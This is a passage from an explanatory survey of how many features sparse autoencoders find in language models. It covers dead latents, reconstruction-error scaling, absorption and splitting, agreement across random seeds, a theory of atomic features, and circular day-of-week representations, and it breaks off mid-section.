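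In 2023, *(tentatively) Found 600+ Monosemantic Features in a Small LM Using Sparse Autoencoders* used agreement between dictionaries to count features directly. The author trained two dictionaries on a layer of 2,048 neurons in Pythia-70M, a small open language model, and treated a latent as a likely feature if the other dictionary contained a very similar one. He checked the 70 best-matched latents by hand, for about two minutes each. The one he studied in detail fired on dollar signs that mark mathematical formulas. Adding the word "sold" to the text sharply reduced its activity, as expected if it distinguishes formulas from prices.

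The author counted more than 600 features this way but expected that 8,000 to 16,000 could be found, or four to eight per neuron. The post gives no calculation for the larger range. The smaller figure depends on how similar two latents must be to count as a match, and on a strict threshold for how often a latent must fire to count as alive. Most of the poorly matched latents were "dead", meaning they fired fewer than ten times in a sample of 500,000 tokens. A latent for a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would fire about five times in that sample and so count as dead. After training on more data, the author also found latents that seemed meaningful but that only one of the two dictionaries had learned. So the 600 are better described as the features that two particular dictionaries shared.

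### Dictionaries with millions of latents

Later dictionaries were larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three of them on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

| Network | Dictionary size, m | Dead latents | Live latents |
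|---|---|---|---|
| One-layer transformer (Bricken and colleagues) | 4,096 | 4% | 3,928 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| Claude 3 Sonnet (Templeton and colleagues) | 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million |
| GPT-4 (Gao and colleagues) | 16 million | 7% | about 15 million |

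By Conjecture's test, the many dead latents in the 34-million dictionary would suggest that it had more latents than Sonnet has features. Templeton and colleagues drew the opposite conclusion. They expected better training to reduce the number of dead latents, and Gao and colleagues' 7 per cent supports this, although it came from a different network. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Sonnet has, but they thought it quite likely that they were "orders of magnitude short". They expected that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

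Their main evidence that features were missing came from lists of known concepts. Sonnet could name every London borough, and dozens of streets in many of them, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60 per cent of the boroughs. To check whether a concept had a latent, the researchers gave Sonnet a prompt that mentioned the concept and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. Sonnet then explained each latent, and a human rater judged whether any explanation singled out the concept.

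They used this procedure on chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category, and compared the results with how often each name appears in text. Common concepts nearly always had their own latent, and rare ones usually didn't. For all three dictionaries, the chance of finding a latent passed 50 per cent at a frequency slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. With 12 million live latents, this frequency was a little under one mention per 12 million tokens. When they rescaled the frequencies by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

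This is probably the most useful result for anyone hoping to count concepts with an SAE. It implies that finding a dedicated latent for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion live latents. Templeton and colleagues speculate that the pattern comes from Zipf's law, which says that the nth most common item in a collection has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/n. If a dictionary learns the most common concepts first, N live latents will cover concepts with frequencies down to the order of 1/N. This relationship doesn't show where the list of concepts ends, so the dictionary size mainly determines how rare a concept can be and still be counted.

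A missing latent is harder to interpret. The SAEs learned from text much like Sonnet's own training data, so a rare concept might lack a latent because Sonnet doesn't represent it or because the SAE saw too few examples. Sonnet evidently had information about the London boroughs, which suggests that their missing latents were at least partly due to the dictionary. However, Sonnet may also represent some concepts by combining others. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together be enough to identify New York City. The inventory would then need no separate latent for New York City, just as the list of three colours and three shapes needs no separate entry for "blue square".

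### How the error falls as dictionaries grow

Gao and colleagues measured how the reconstruction error changes with dictionary size. Their SAEs keep only the k largest latents on each input, so k is fixed and only m varies. The error L is the share of variance left unexplained. Their formula for GPT-4 is

$$L(m,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \ln k + \beta_m \ln m + \gamma \ln k \ln m} + e^{\zeta + \eta \ln k}$$

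with α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_m = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085. If 128 latents are active at a time, this simplifies to roughly

$$L(m,128) \approx 2.14\,m^{-0.22} + 0.18$$

A million latents would then leave about 28 per cent of the variance unexplained, and 16 million about 23 per cent. Each doubling of the dictionary removes about 14 per cent of the first term, so halving that term takes about 23 times as many latents. The curve has no bend that would mark the true number of features. Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing errors across dictionary sizes is not entirely fair, because a larger dictionary can convey more information with the same number of active latents. The error should therefore fall somewhat even if the extra latents correspond to nothing in the network.

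The second term, 0.18, is the error that would remain however many latents the dictionary had. Gao and colleagues did not initially expect to need this term, but it made their formula fit substantially better. They suggest that the activations may contain unstructured noise, or structure that a sparse list of directions captures poorly. Curved features would be one example of such structure.

The formula can't hold for every dictionary size, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct every possible activation vector perfectly with one active latent, by having a separate latent for each. Such a dictionary would reveal nothing about the network's features, so a good reconstruction isn't enough to show that the latents are features.

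The amount of training required also limits the count. Templeton and colleagues reason that if an SAE needs a certain number of examples of each feature to learn it, training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents. Gao and colleagues measured slower growth for GPT-4, with the number of tokens needed roughly proportional to m^0.65, where m is the number of latents. They note that this slower growth can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

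### Variance that no latent explains

The Sonnet dictionaries explained at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, with fewer than 300 latents active per token on average. The number of missing features implied by the remaining variance (up to 35 per cent) depends almost entirely on how common those features are.

Suppose that about 300 latents explain 65 per cent of the variance on a typical token, and that active features contribute about equally and overlap little. About 160 missing features active on each token could then explain the other 35 per cent. If each missing feature occurs on one token in a thousand, there would be about 160,000 of them. If each occurs on one in a billion, there would be about 160 billion. The unexplained variance is the same in both cases, and if some of it is noise, both numbers are too high.

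The same calculation shows that a dictionary could miss a huge number of rare concepts and still explain almost as much of the variance. A million missing features that each occur once in a billion tokens would together account for only about two millionths of the variance. Concepts this rare therefore can't be the main reason for the gap unless there are an enormous number of them.

Researchers can also assess what an SAE misses by replacing the activations with its reconstruction and measuring how much worse the network predicts text. Bricken and colleagues compared this damage with the damage from setting the layer's activations to zero. By this measure, their 4,096-latent dictionary preserved 79 per cent of the layer's contribution, and one with 131,072 latents and the same sparsity penalty preserved 94.5 per cent. They advised treating these percentages with caution because they expected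 a long tail of features in which each further improvement requires more latents than the last.

On the same kind of measure, Gao and colleagues' dictionary for GPT-4 scored 98.2 per cent. But even a poor reconstruction scores high on this measure, because the baseline is setting the layer to zero, which damages GPT-4 badly. They therefore preferred to measure how much computing power it would take to train a model that predicts text equally well. With the reconstruction in place, GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about 10 per cent of the computing power used to train GPT-4. The part of the activations that the dictionary misses therefore matters a good deal to GPT-4's behaviour, whether or not it consists of separate features.

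### Latents from random directions and shuffled networks

A count could also be too high, because an SAE will produce latents from almost any data. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the entries within each weight matrix of their transformer. This kept the individual weights but removed whatever structure training had created. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations.

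Many of the resulting latents fired on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. Others, which the researchers couldn't interpret, fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts such as computer code. The researchers concluded that training had given the original network richer structure than the text alone would produce. That conclusion seems fair, although the comparison relied on their own reading of the latents.

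The control is more worrying for counting. The shuffled network had no learned concepts, but counting its live latents would still give a number. An interpretability filter would remove the arbitrary latents but probably keep the single-token ones, since "fires on the word *nature*" is a clear and accurate explanation. The single-token latents exist because different tokens produce different activations even in a shuffled network.

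Korznikov and others (2026) tested the latents' directions by constraining SAEs so that these directions barely moved from their random starting points. Shi and colleagues report that the constrained SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. Evaluations of this kind measure, for example, how well a description in words predicts when a latent will fire, or how an edit along its direction changes the network's output.

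The random directions are very unlikely to have matched real features by chance. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the closest of a million random directions to any given feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with it, so the two are nearly perpendicular. The result so far suggests that a dictionary can score well on these evaluations without finding the network's own feature directions. If so, good scores are weak evidence that the number of latents equals the number of features.

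The evidence is stronger for some individual latents. When Bricken and colleagues silenced a latent that fired on Arabic script, the network became worse at predicting Arabic text. Templeton and colleagues set a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum value, and Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. The SAEs were trained only to reconstruct activations, without data on these effects, so the two latents are unlikely to be mere artefacts. But the researchers chose both examples partly because they were easy to interpret, so the results don't show what share of the other latents would pass the same tests.

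Estimating that share would require a random sample of latents and a control dictionary. Suppose that 80 per cent of sampled latents passed a test, but so did 75 per cent of latents in a control dictionary with random directions. Only the difference of 5 percentage points would be evidence that training had found features. In a dictionary with 12 million live latents, that would be 600,000 latents, even though 9.6 million would pass the test. The dictionary may also lack latents for many features that the network represents, so its number of live latents is neither an upper nor a lower bound on M.

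## Do different dictionaries find the same concepts in one network?

Dictionaries trained on the same layer's activations usually share only some of their latents. If the layer has a definite inventory of features, the dictionaries should largely agree, even when they differ in size, random starting weights or training texts. How many latents they share depends on the type of dictionary and on the rule for deciding that two latents match.

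### Splitting, absorption and hedging

Bricken and colleagues found a latent in a small dictionary that fired on base64, a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three narrower latents in its place, one of which fired on digits. Researchers call this feature splitting. It needn't threaten a count, because the narrower latents may be further features of the network. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, an open language model from Google, and found one latent for tokens that start with "l" and another for tokens that start with "L". To detect such splits, they trained a classifier for "starts with L" on the single most useful latent, then on the best two, and so on. They recorded a split whenever one more latent raised the classifier's F1 score by more than 0.03. (F1 reaches 1 only if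 a classifier has no misses and no false alarms.)

However, an SAE can also split a feature that has no finer parts. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and others that used two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. Only two features generated the data, but a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two over a wide range of sparsity penalties. The extra latents only helped describe each point's position within its cloud.

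Absorption affects pairs of features in which one implies the other. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also a word that starts with S. Suppose that the network represents "starts with S" and "short" by perpendicular directions $w_1$ and $w_2$ of length one, so that the activations for "short" are $w_1 + w_2$. A dictionary with those two directions needs both latents for this word. But the SAE can move a fraction δ of the first direction into the second latent, whose direction becomes $w_2 + \delta w_1$, and reduce the first latent's activity on "short" to 1 − δ. The reconstruction is still perfect:

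$$(1-\delta)\,w_1 + (w_2 + \delta w_1) = w_1 + w_2$$

The total activity on "short" falls from 2 to 2 − δ, so the sparsity penalty is lowest when δ = 1 and the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short". If every latent's direction must have length one, the total falls from 2 to about 1.41, so absorption still lowers the penalty. Shi and colleagues point out that this calculation covers only one family of dictionaries and doesn't prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs.

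Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect in a toy experiment with four perpendicular features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only with a second, more general feature, the latent for the general feature stopped firing whenever the specific feature was present, and the other two latents were unaffected.

They also found a real case in Gemma. One latent classified words that start with S fairly well (F1 of 0.81) but did not fire on "short", where a latent for that word fired instead. The "short" latent's direction overlapped only slightly with the direction for "starts with S", but it fired about five times as strongly as the usual latent, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. Removing the "short" latent greatly weakened the network's tendency to name S as the first letter. Removing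 it had no significant effect once the researchers had taken the "starts with S" component out of its direction.

Across hundreds of dictionaries, the average absorption rate reached about 35 per cent and was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. The rate is the share of words whose first letter a linear probe classified correctly but for which a latent other than the usual ones had absorbed the letter information. The measure depends on thresholds that Chanin and colleagues chose by inspection, and it probably misses some cases because it requires the usual latents to be completely inactive and a single other latent to dominate. The tests on language models cover only first letters.

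Absorption may leave the number of latents correct, with two latents for two features. But no one would attribute the concept "starts with S, except for *short*" to the network, and a researcher may need a long list of word-specific latents to cover "starts with S".

Hedging, the opposite error to splitting, occurs in dictionaries that are too small. Shi and colleagues explain that when there are fewer latents than features, an SAE can reduce its reconstruction error by merging correlated features into one latent. Suppose one feature is present on 25 per cent of inputs and a second, perpendicular one on 5 per cent, always together with the first. With only one latent and no biases, the best direction is tilted about 13 degrees from the first feature towards the second, which lowers the average squared error from 0.05 to 0.038. The reconstruction term causes this merging, so weakening the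 sparsity penalty wouldn't help.

A latent that merges features is an error only if the network itself represents those features separately. How a dictionary mixes features also depends on how many latents are active. According to Shi and colleagues, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that dictionaries mixed correlated features when too few latents were active and learned other uninformative mixtures when too many were. They concluded that many commonly used dictionaries have too few active latents.

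### Moving latents between dictionaries

A larger dictionary might contain new features or only finer versions of old ones. To distinguish these possibilities, Leask and colleagues inserted latents from one SAE into another, a method called stitching. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents each, on one layer of GPT-2 small, and used two published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B.

They call an inserted latent novel if it lowers the smaller dictionary's reconstruction error, because it adds information that dictionary lacked, and a reconstruction latent if it raises the error, because it duplicates existing latents. Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted latents by cosine similarity. In GPT-2, a latent counted as novel if its similarity to every latent in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. For Gemma they used 0.4, so the number of novel latents partly depends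 on a cut-off that they adjusted for each network.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 had no close counterpart in the smaller one, which had 768 latents. One of the 657 fired on the phrase "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest latent in the smaller dictionary was only about 0.3. On text where this latent fired, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger dictionary's was 0.29 higher. According to Shi and colleagues, adding all 657 to the smaller dictionary lowered its error by about 10 per cent, so the smaller dictionary was incomplete.

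The other 879 latents resembled ones in the smaller dictionary. Leask and colleagues could swap them in if they removed the related old latents, and these swaps usually lowered both the error and the number of active latents. Sometimes two or more new latents replaced an old one, as in ordinary splitting. But some new latents resembled several old ones, which suggests that the larger dictionary had combined concepts, as when a "blue square" latent replaces "blue" and "square".

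They looked for such combinations by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the latent directions of another SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents and learned to rebuild each of the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary from about four of them. The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, Germany and words starting with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, a language model picked the right latent from five options 73 per cent of the time (guessing would give 20 per cent). The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents.

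This is good evidence that many latents in large dictionaries share parts, but weaker evidence that they consist only of those parts. The meta-SAE explained 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and the remaining 45 per cent could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. The test also used only the dictionary's weights, so it doesn't show whether GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from simpler ones, or whether later layers use it as a unit.

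### Changing only the random seed

A random seed determines an SAE's initial weights. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs that differed only in this seed. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. An algorithm then paired the latents one-to-one across the two SAEs to maximize their average similarity. Paulo and Belrose counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case.

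Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared, and the figure fell to 30 per cent for two dictionaries of 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta. Even with nine dictionaries trained on Pythia from different seeds, about 35 per cent of an average dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight. Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A single dictionary therefore misses many interpretable latents that another run would find.

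Other studies report much higher agreement, as the following table shows. Their matching rules vary somewhat, but all use a similarity threshold of 0.7. TopK SAEs keep a fixed number of latents active, while ReLU SAEs use a sparsity penalty.

| Network and type of SAE | Dictionary size, m | Latents that recur |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, ReLU (Leask and colleagues) | 3,072 | 94% in one other run |
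| Pythia 160M, TopK (Paulo and Belrose) | 32,768 | 42% in one other run |
| Llama 3 8B, TopK (Paulo and Belrose) | 131,072 | 30% in one other run |
| GPT-2, TopK, k = 64 (Gerasimov and colleagues) | 16,384 | 75% in one other run, on average |
| Pythia 70M, TopK, k = 64 (Lim and colleagues) | 8,192 | 64% in both of two other runs |
| Pythia 70M, TopK, k = 256 (Lim and colleagues) | 8,192 | 3.4% in both of two other runs |

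Paulo and Belrose found that agreement fell as they added latents or allowed more of them to be active at once, and rose with longer training. Agreement was also higher for SAEs with a sparsity penalty. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that ReLU dictionaries were more stable but reconstructed activations less accurately at a similar sparsity level. A researcher therefore can't simply take the latents of the most stable kind of dictionary as the true inventory, because separately trained dictionaries of that kind may agree while leaving more of the activations unexplained.

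Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, which let them estimate how often each latent recurs. About 52 per cent of latents were stable, with a match in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and about 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. Relatively few were in between. Removing stable latents damaged both the reconstruction and the network's predictions far more than removing unstable ones, even when four times as many unstable latents were removed to make up for their lower firing rate. Longer training reduced the unstable share, but only to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off after 10 billion tokens.

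At least some unstable latents reflect real structure. Together, the unstable latents occupied a region of the activation space with fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones, and this region was much the same across seeds. If several features share a plane, different SAEs may describe the plane with different pairs of directions and reconstruct it equally well. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in synthetic data with 100 features, 20 of which shared a plane. The other 80 recurred in nearly every run, while the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. They don't claim that this explains every unstable latent in GPT-2.

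They also applied the method to a GPT-2 with random weights. Most latents did not recur across seeds, although their descriptions could still score well on an automated test. Comparing seeds can therefore expose meaningless latents that an interpretability filter would let through.

In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) looked for signs within a single dictionary that a latent would recur. Latents with many close neighbours recurred more often than isolated ones, although they had expected isolated latents to be the most stable because each seed would have to find them. A latent in a crowded region might be matched to the wrong neighbour, so they compared when matched latents fired. The median correlation was 0.90, compared with 0.03 or less for the second-best match, so most matches seem to be genuine. The collapse at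 k = 256 in the table is harder to interpret, because only 21 per cent of those latents fired often enough to analyse, and about 16 per cent of these were stable.

Features with similar directions may still affect the network differently, so *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends that studies also report how many matched pairs pass a test on the network's output.

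### A theory with a unique inventory

The evidence so far is compatible with the network having a definite set of concepts and each dictionary recovering only some of them. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) formalize this idea in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that the linear representation hypothesis holds exactly and that the network has M features, which they call atomic, with at most k active on any input. They also assume that any 2k of the feature directions have so little redundancy that two different sets of k features never produce the same activations.

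Their first theorem compares this inventory with any other dictionary that rebuilds all the activations exactly and meets the same condition on its directions. The result depends on the features being *rich*, which roughly means that every set of k features occurs together in some inputs, with strengths that vary freely. Given richness:

- No exact dictionary can manage with fewer than k active latents on every input.
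- A dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2k of them on some input.
- A dictionary with M latents, of which at most k are active at a time, must be the atomic inventory itself, perhaps in a different order.

The first of these holds because any k − 1 latents can produce only activations in a space of k − 1 dimensions, and a finite dictionary has a finite number of such spaces. If k features vary freely, their activations fill k dimensions, which a finite number of lower-dimensional spaces can't cover, just as a finite number of lines can't cover a plane.

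For the second, Peng and colleagues link each atomic feature to the latents that rebuild its direction. They show that if the dictionary always uses fewer than 2k latents, every group of features is linked to at least as many latents as there are features in the group. By Hall's theorem, each feature can then be paired with a different latent, so the dictionary needs at least M latents. They give an informal example of why a dictionary might use extra latents. Someone who has a word for "tree by a sidewalk" but none for "tree" has to describe a lone tree as "tree by a sidewalk" minus "sidewalk", which takes two words instead of one.

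This makes M the size of the smallest exact dictionary that never needs more than k latents. But the theorem allows larger dictionaries. For example, adding a "blue square" latent to the atomic inventory would let some inputs be described with fewer latents, without raising the maximum number active. An SAE trained with more than M latents might well learn such a latent, because its loss rewards using fewer latents on average, not only in the worst case. So even if the theory is right, training larger and larger SAEs wouldn't necessarily reveal the size of the atomic inventory.

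Real dictionaries are probably too small and never exact, and for these Peng and colleagues prove what they call the recovery principle. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and number the features from the most to the least common. A dictionary with m latents, the right sparsity level and a loss close to the best possible will approximately recover feature i if

$$p_i \;\geq\; C\,(p_{m+1} + p_{m+2} + \dots + p_M)$$

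The constant C depends on how accurate the recovery must be but not on m or M. The sum on the right is the average number of features active per input, excluding the m most common features. As the dictionary grows, this sum shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer features. Features that a small dictionary recovers should therefore reappear in larger ones, and dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both.

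The guarantee is weak for realistic frequencies. The theorem guarantees nothing if C is at least 1 and an average input has at least one active feature beyond the m most common, because no feature can be active on more than 100 per cent of inputs. If the frequency of the ith feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, a dictionary of 4,096 latents is guaranteed to recover only on the order of 64 features. Peng and colleagues recovered many more in simulations. The theory therefore predicts a shared core but not its size.

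### Why coloured shapes escape the theorem

For the additive network of coloured shapes, the six simple latents need two per picture, and according to the theorem no dictionary should need fewer. But the dictionary of nine compounds is exact and uses only one.

The theorem doesn't apply because the pictures aren't rich. Some pairs of features, such as red and green, never occur together. The strengths don't vary either, since "blue" is either fully present or absent. Every blue square therefore has identical activations, which a single latent can reproduce.

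The fixed strengths are the more important failure. Suppose that colours could be pale or vivid and forms faint or sharp, independently of one another, and that the six directions are perpendicular. The blue squares would then fill part of a plane, which one latent couldn't cover. There are nine such planes, one for each combination of colour and form. A dictionary that uses at most two latents per picture needs two in each plane, so it has 18 places to fill. A latent along one of the six simple directions lies in three planes, while any other latent lies in at most one, so six latents can fill the 18 places only if they are the six simple ones. Two colours still never occur together in this example, so richness, though sufficient for uniqueness, isn't always necessary.

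In language, both conditions are doubtful. Richness, taken literally, requires that any k features appear together in some text, but a sentence can't be entirely in French and entirely in Chinese. Variation in strength may be more realistic, since a text can be more or less about tennis, although many grammatical properties seem to be either present or absent. The recovery principle doesn't need every combination to occur, but it does need strengths to vary and no feature to imply another. Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families in which a child feature, such as "algebra", implies a parent, such as "mathematics". This version guarantees only that some latents fire on nearly the same inputs as the parent and child. It doesn't determine the latents' directions, because part of the parent's direction can move into the child's latent without changing which latents fire.

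### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, gemini-embedding-2 (3,072 dimensions) and llama-embed-nemotron-8b (4,096 dimensions), which turn a whole text into a single vector. For each model, they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 latents, on 90 million texts, with 32 to 128 latents active at a time.

In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6 per cent of the directions for Gemini and 69.4 per cent for Nemotron had a match in every larger dictionary. So many wouldn't have persisted if splitting replaced all general latents with narrower ones. Larger SAEs kept about as many general latents as small ones, whereas k-means, which divides the texts into a chosen number of clusters, produced narrower groups as that number rose.

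The second test compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on different texts, such as datasets built from Wikipedia and datasets built from other sources. Between 26 and 59 per cent of directions matched. With principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, at most 15 per cent matched, and usually about 1 per cent. Similar training texts therefore don't make every method produce the same directions.

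The third test concerned parent features that disappear when a dictionary grows. In the Gemini dictionary with 512 latents, one latent fired on nearly all words beginning with "a". With 2,048 latents, the best-matching latent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", for which the SAE had learned separate latents. With 131,072 latents, a general latent reappeared and fired on 93 to 98 per cent of those words, alongside the specific ones.

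Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of pets, dogs and cats. With only one latent, the best direction is mostly "pet", and the latent fires on all of them. With two latents, the SAE learns "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no latent fires on every pet. They call these mixed directions molecules. With three latents, the SAE can learn "pet", "dog" and "cat" separately. Consistent with this account, the directions for different two-letter beginnings had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 in a dictionary with 32,768 latents but only 0.008 in the largest, as if the larger dictionary had removed their shared part.

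However, the larger dictionaries also had more active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller ones as many active latents as the largest, the "a" latent no longer disappeared. At least some splitting is therefore due to an overly strict sparsity level and can be fixed without a larger dictionary. This agrees with Chanin and colleagues' finding that sparser dictionaries absorb more. Raising k may therefore reduce splitting, but in all three studies that varied k across seeds, it also made dictionaries agree less. Both findings could fit the theory if each layer has a correct value of k, but nobody knows that value for a language model.

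The matching threshold of 0.7 is also rather permissive, since it allows an angle of about 45 degrees. In the coloured shapes, the direction of "blue square" has a cosine similarity of 0.707 with both "blue" and "square". We could therefore match the six simple latents to six different compounds and conclude that all six had persisted, although no latent in the larger dictionary fires on all blue shapes. Comparing when latents fire would avoid this mistake, because the correlation between "blue" and "blue square" is only 0.5 if all nine pictures are equally common. Peng and colleagues also made this comparison, and when they required a correlation of 0.7, 59.7 per cent of Gemini's latents and 66.4 per cent of Nemotron's persisted, so most of the result holds.

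A persistent latent is reproducible, but it could still be a compound. If every SAE learns one latent for "blue square" instead of separate latents for "blue" and "square", that latent will persist. The evidence is mixed on whether common features are the most stable, as the recovery principle implies. Peng and colleagues found that common latents persisted more often, but Lim and colleagues found that a latent's frequency barely predicted whether it would recur with another seed. Given one stable and one unstable latent, frequency alone ranked them correctly 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and 82 per cent for the measure of crowding.

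The tests cover only embedding models, and Peng and colleagues suggest repeating them on the internal activations of language models. They do not estimate M. If every persistent direction in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary were an atomic feature, the model would have at least about 2,970 of them, slightly fewer than its 3,072 dimensions. The persistence is decent evidence for a stable core, but this lower bound is too low to narrow down M much.

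### Estimating the total from the overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second sample. If 40 per cent of the second sample have marks, the first catch probably contained about 40 per cent of the fish. Two dictionaries of the same layer could serve as the two catches, and an entry in the second that matches one in the first would count as a marked fish. The calculation below illustrates the method and is not a published estimate for any network.

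Suppose that two dictionaries have 16,384 latents each and share 40 per cent of them, or about 6,554. The estimate is

$$\hat M = \frac{16{,}384 \times 16{,}384}{6{,}554} \approx 40{,}960$$

This assumes that every latent is a feature, that every feature is equally likely to be found, and that finding it in one dictionary doesn't affect the chance of finding it in the other. All three assumptions are probably false.

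Common features are easier to find, which biases the estimate downwards. Suppose both dictionaries contain the same 5,461 common features, and each of 109,227 rare features has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in each dictionary. Each dictionary then contains about 16,384 features, and they share about 6,554, as before. But the layer has nearly 115,000 features, almost three times the estimate. Features that no SAE would ever find could raise the true number further without affecting the overlap. Training both dictionaries on the same texts in the same order also biases the estimate downwards, because it makes them more likely to contain the same features.

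Spurious latents bias the estimate upwards. If 30 per cent of the latents in each dictionary are artefacts of the random seed and never recur, each dictionary has only 11,469 real features. With the same overlap of 6,554, the estimated total would be about 20,000, half the original estimate. If none of the unmatched latents are real, the total is the 6,554 features that both dictionaries share. Splitting can also inflate the estimate by replacing one feature with several latents that vary from run to run.

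Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries let us test the assumption that every latent is equally likely to recur. If each latent had a 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the other eight dictionaries, about 1.3 per cent of latents (0.58⁸) would have no match in any of them. Paulo and Belrose found that about 35 per cent had none. This looks much more like a mixture of latents that recur readily and latents that hardly ever do, which Gerasimov and colleagues found directly in GPT-2.

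The estimate also depends on the dictionary size. For two dictionaries of equal size, it is the number of latents in each, m, divided by the fraction they share, so it can never be smaller than m. Leask and colleagues found 94 per cent agreement between dictionaries of 3,072 latents, which would imply about 3,270 features in a layer of GPT-2 small. Gerasimov and colleagues found an average of 75 per cent agreement with 16,384 latents, which would imply about 21,800 features in a neighbouring layer. The two studies used different kinds of SAE, but a sevenfold difference between adjacent layers is more likely to come from the dictionaries than from the network.

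## What if a concept is not a single direction?

So far we have counted each direction as one feature, but some concepts need more than one direction. The days of the week follow one another in a cycle, and several language models represent them as points around a circle in a plane. A single direction can't represent a circle, because moving along it never leads back to the start.

If a concept can fill a plane or a curved surface, the number of directions no longer equals the number of concepts. We could instead count whole multidimensional features, or the parts of the weights that compute with them, and each choice gives a different number.

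### The days of the week

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud et al., 2024) extends the definition of a feature to several dimensions. Roughly, a two-dimensional feature is irreducible if no choice of axes splits it into two independent features, or into two that never occur together. A circle is irreducible because knowing one coordinate leaves only two possible values for the other. The researchers used SAEs to search for irreducible features and found circles for the days and months in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open language model. They also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B used such circles to work out, for example, which day comes two days after Monday.

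There are at least five ways to count the concepts in this circle.

| Count | Unit | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Variables | "Day of the week" is one concept that takes different values |
| 2 | Dimensions | Each coordinate counts, although neither corresponds to a familiar concept |
| 4 | Latents along the axes | Latents can't be negative, so each axis needs two |
| 7 | Values | Each day is a concept of its own |
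| No limit | Points on the circle | Positions between the days also mean something, such as "late on Monday" |

Suppose the seven days are equally spaced on a circle of radius one. Four latents along the axes reconstruct every day exactly, with an average total activity of about 1.27. Seven latents, one for each day, do so with a total activity of 1. An SAE's sparsity penalty therefore favours seven, as it favoured the nine compounds for the coloured shapes.

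Counting concepts by linear readouts gives yet another answer. An exact readout for "Monday" would have to give 0 for the other six days. But a linear readout of the plane gives 0 only along a line, and a line meets a circle at no more than two points, so no day has an exact readout. With a threshold, a readout can pick out any of the 42 runs of neighbouring days, including "weekend", but not "Monday or Thursday".

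### Seven points or a continuous ring

If the arcs between the days also have meaning, the ring is continuous and has no definite number of values to count. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shifted a day's activations towards the previous day. Wurgaft and others (2026) drew a smooth curve through the seven days and found that moving activations along it changed the model's behaviour smoothly.

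Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested both interpretations, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. They moved the activations around the curve in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days. The same movement at layer 28, close to the output, changed it more smoothly. This may explain the earlier result, because a late change affects the word probabilities fairly directly, while an early one passes through many layers that can amplify or suppress it.

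They then looked for texts that put activations on the arcs:

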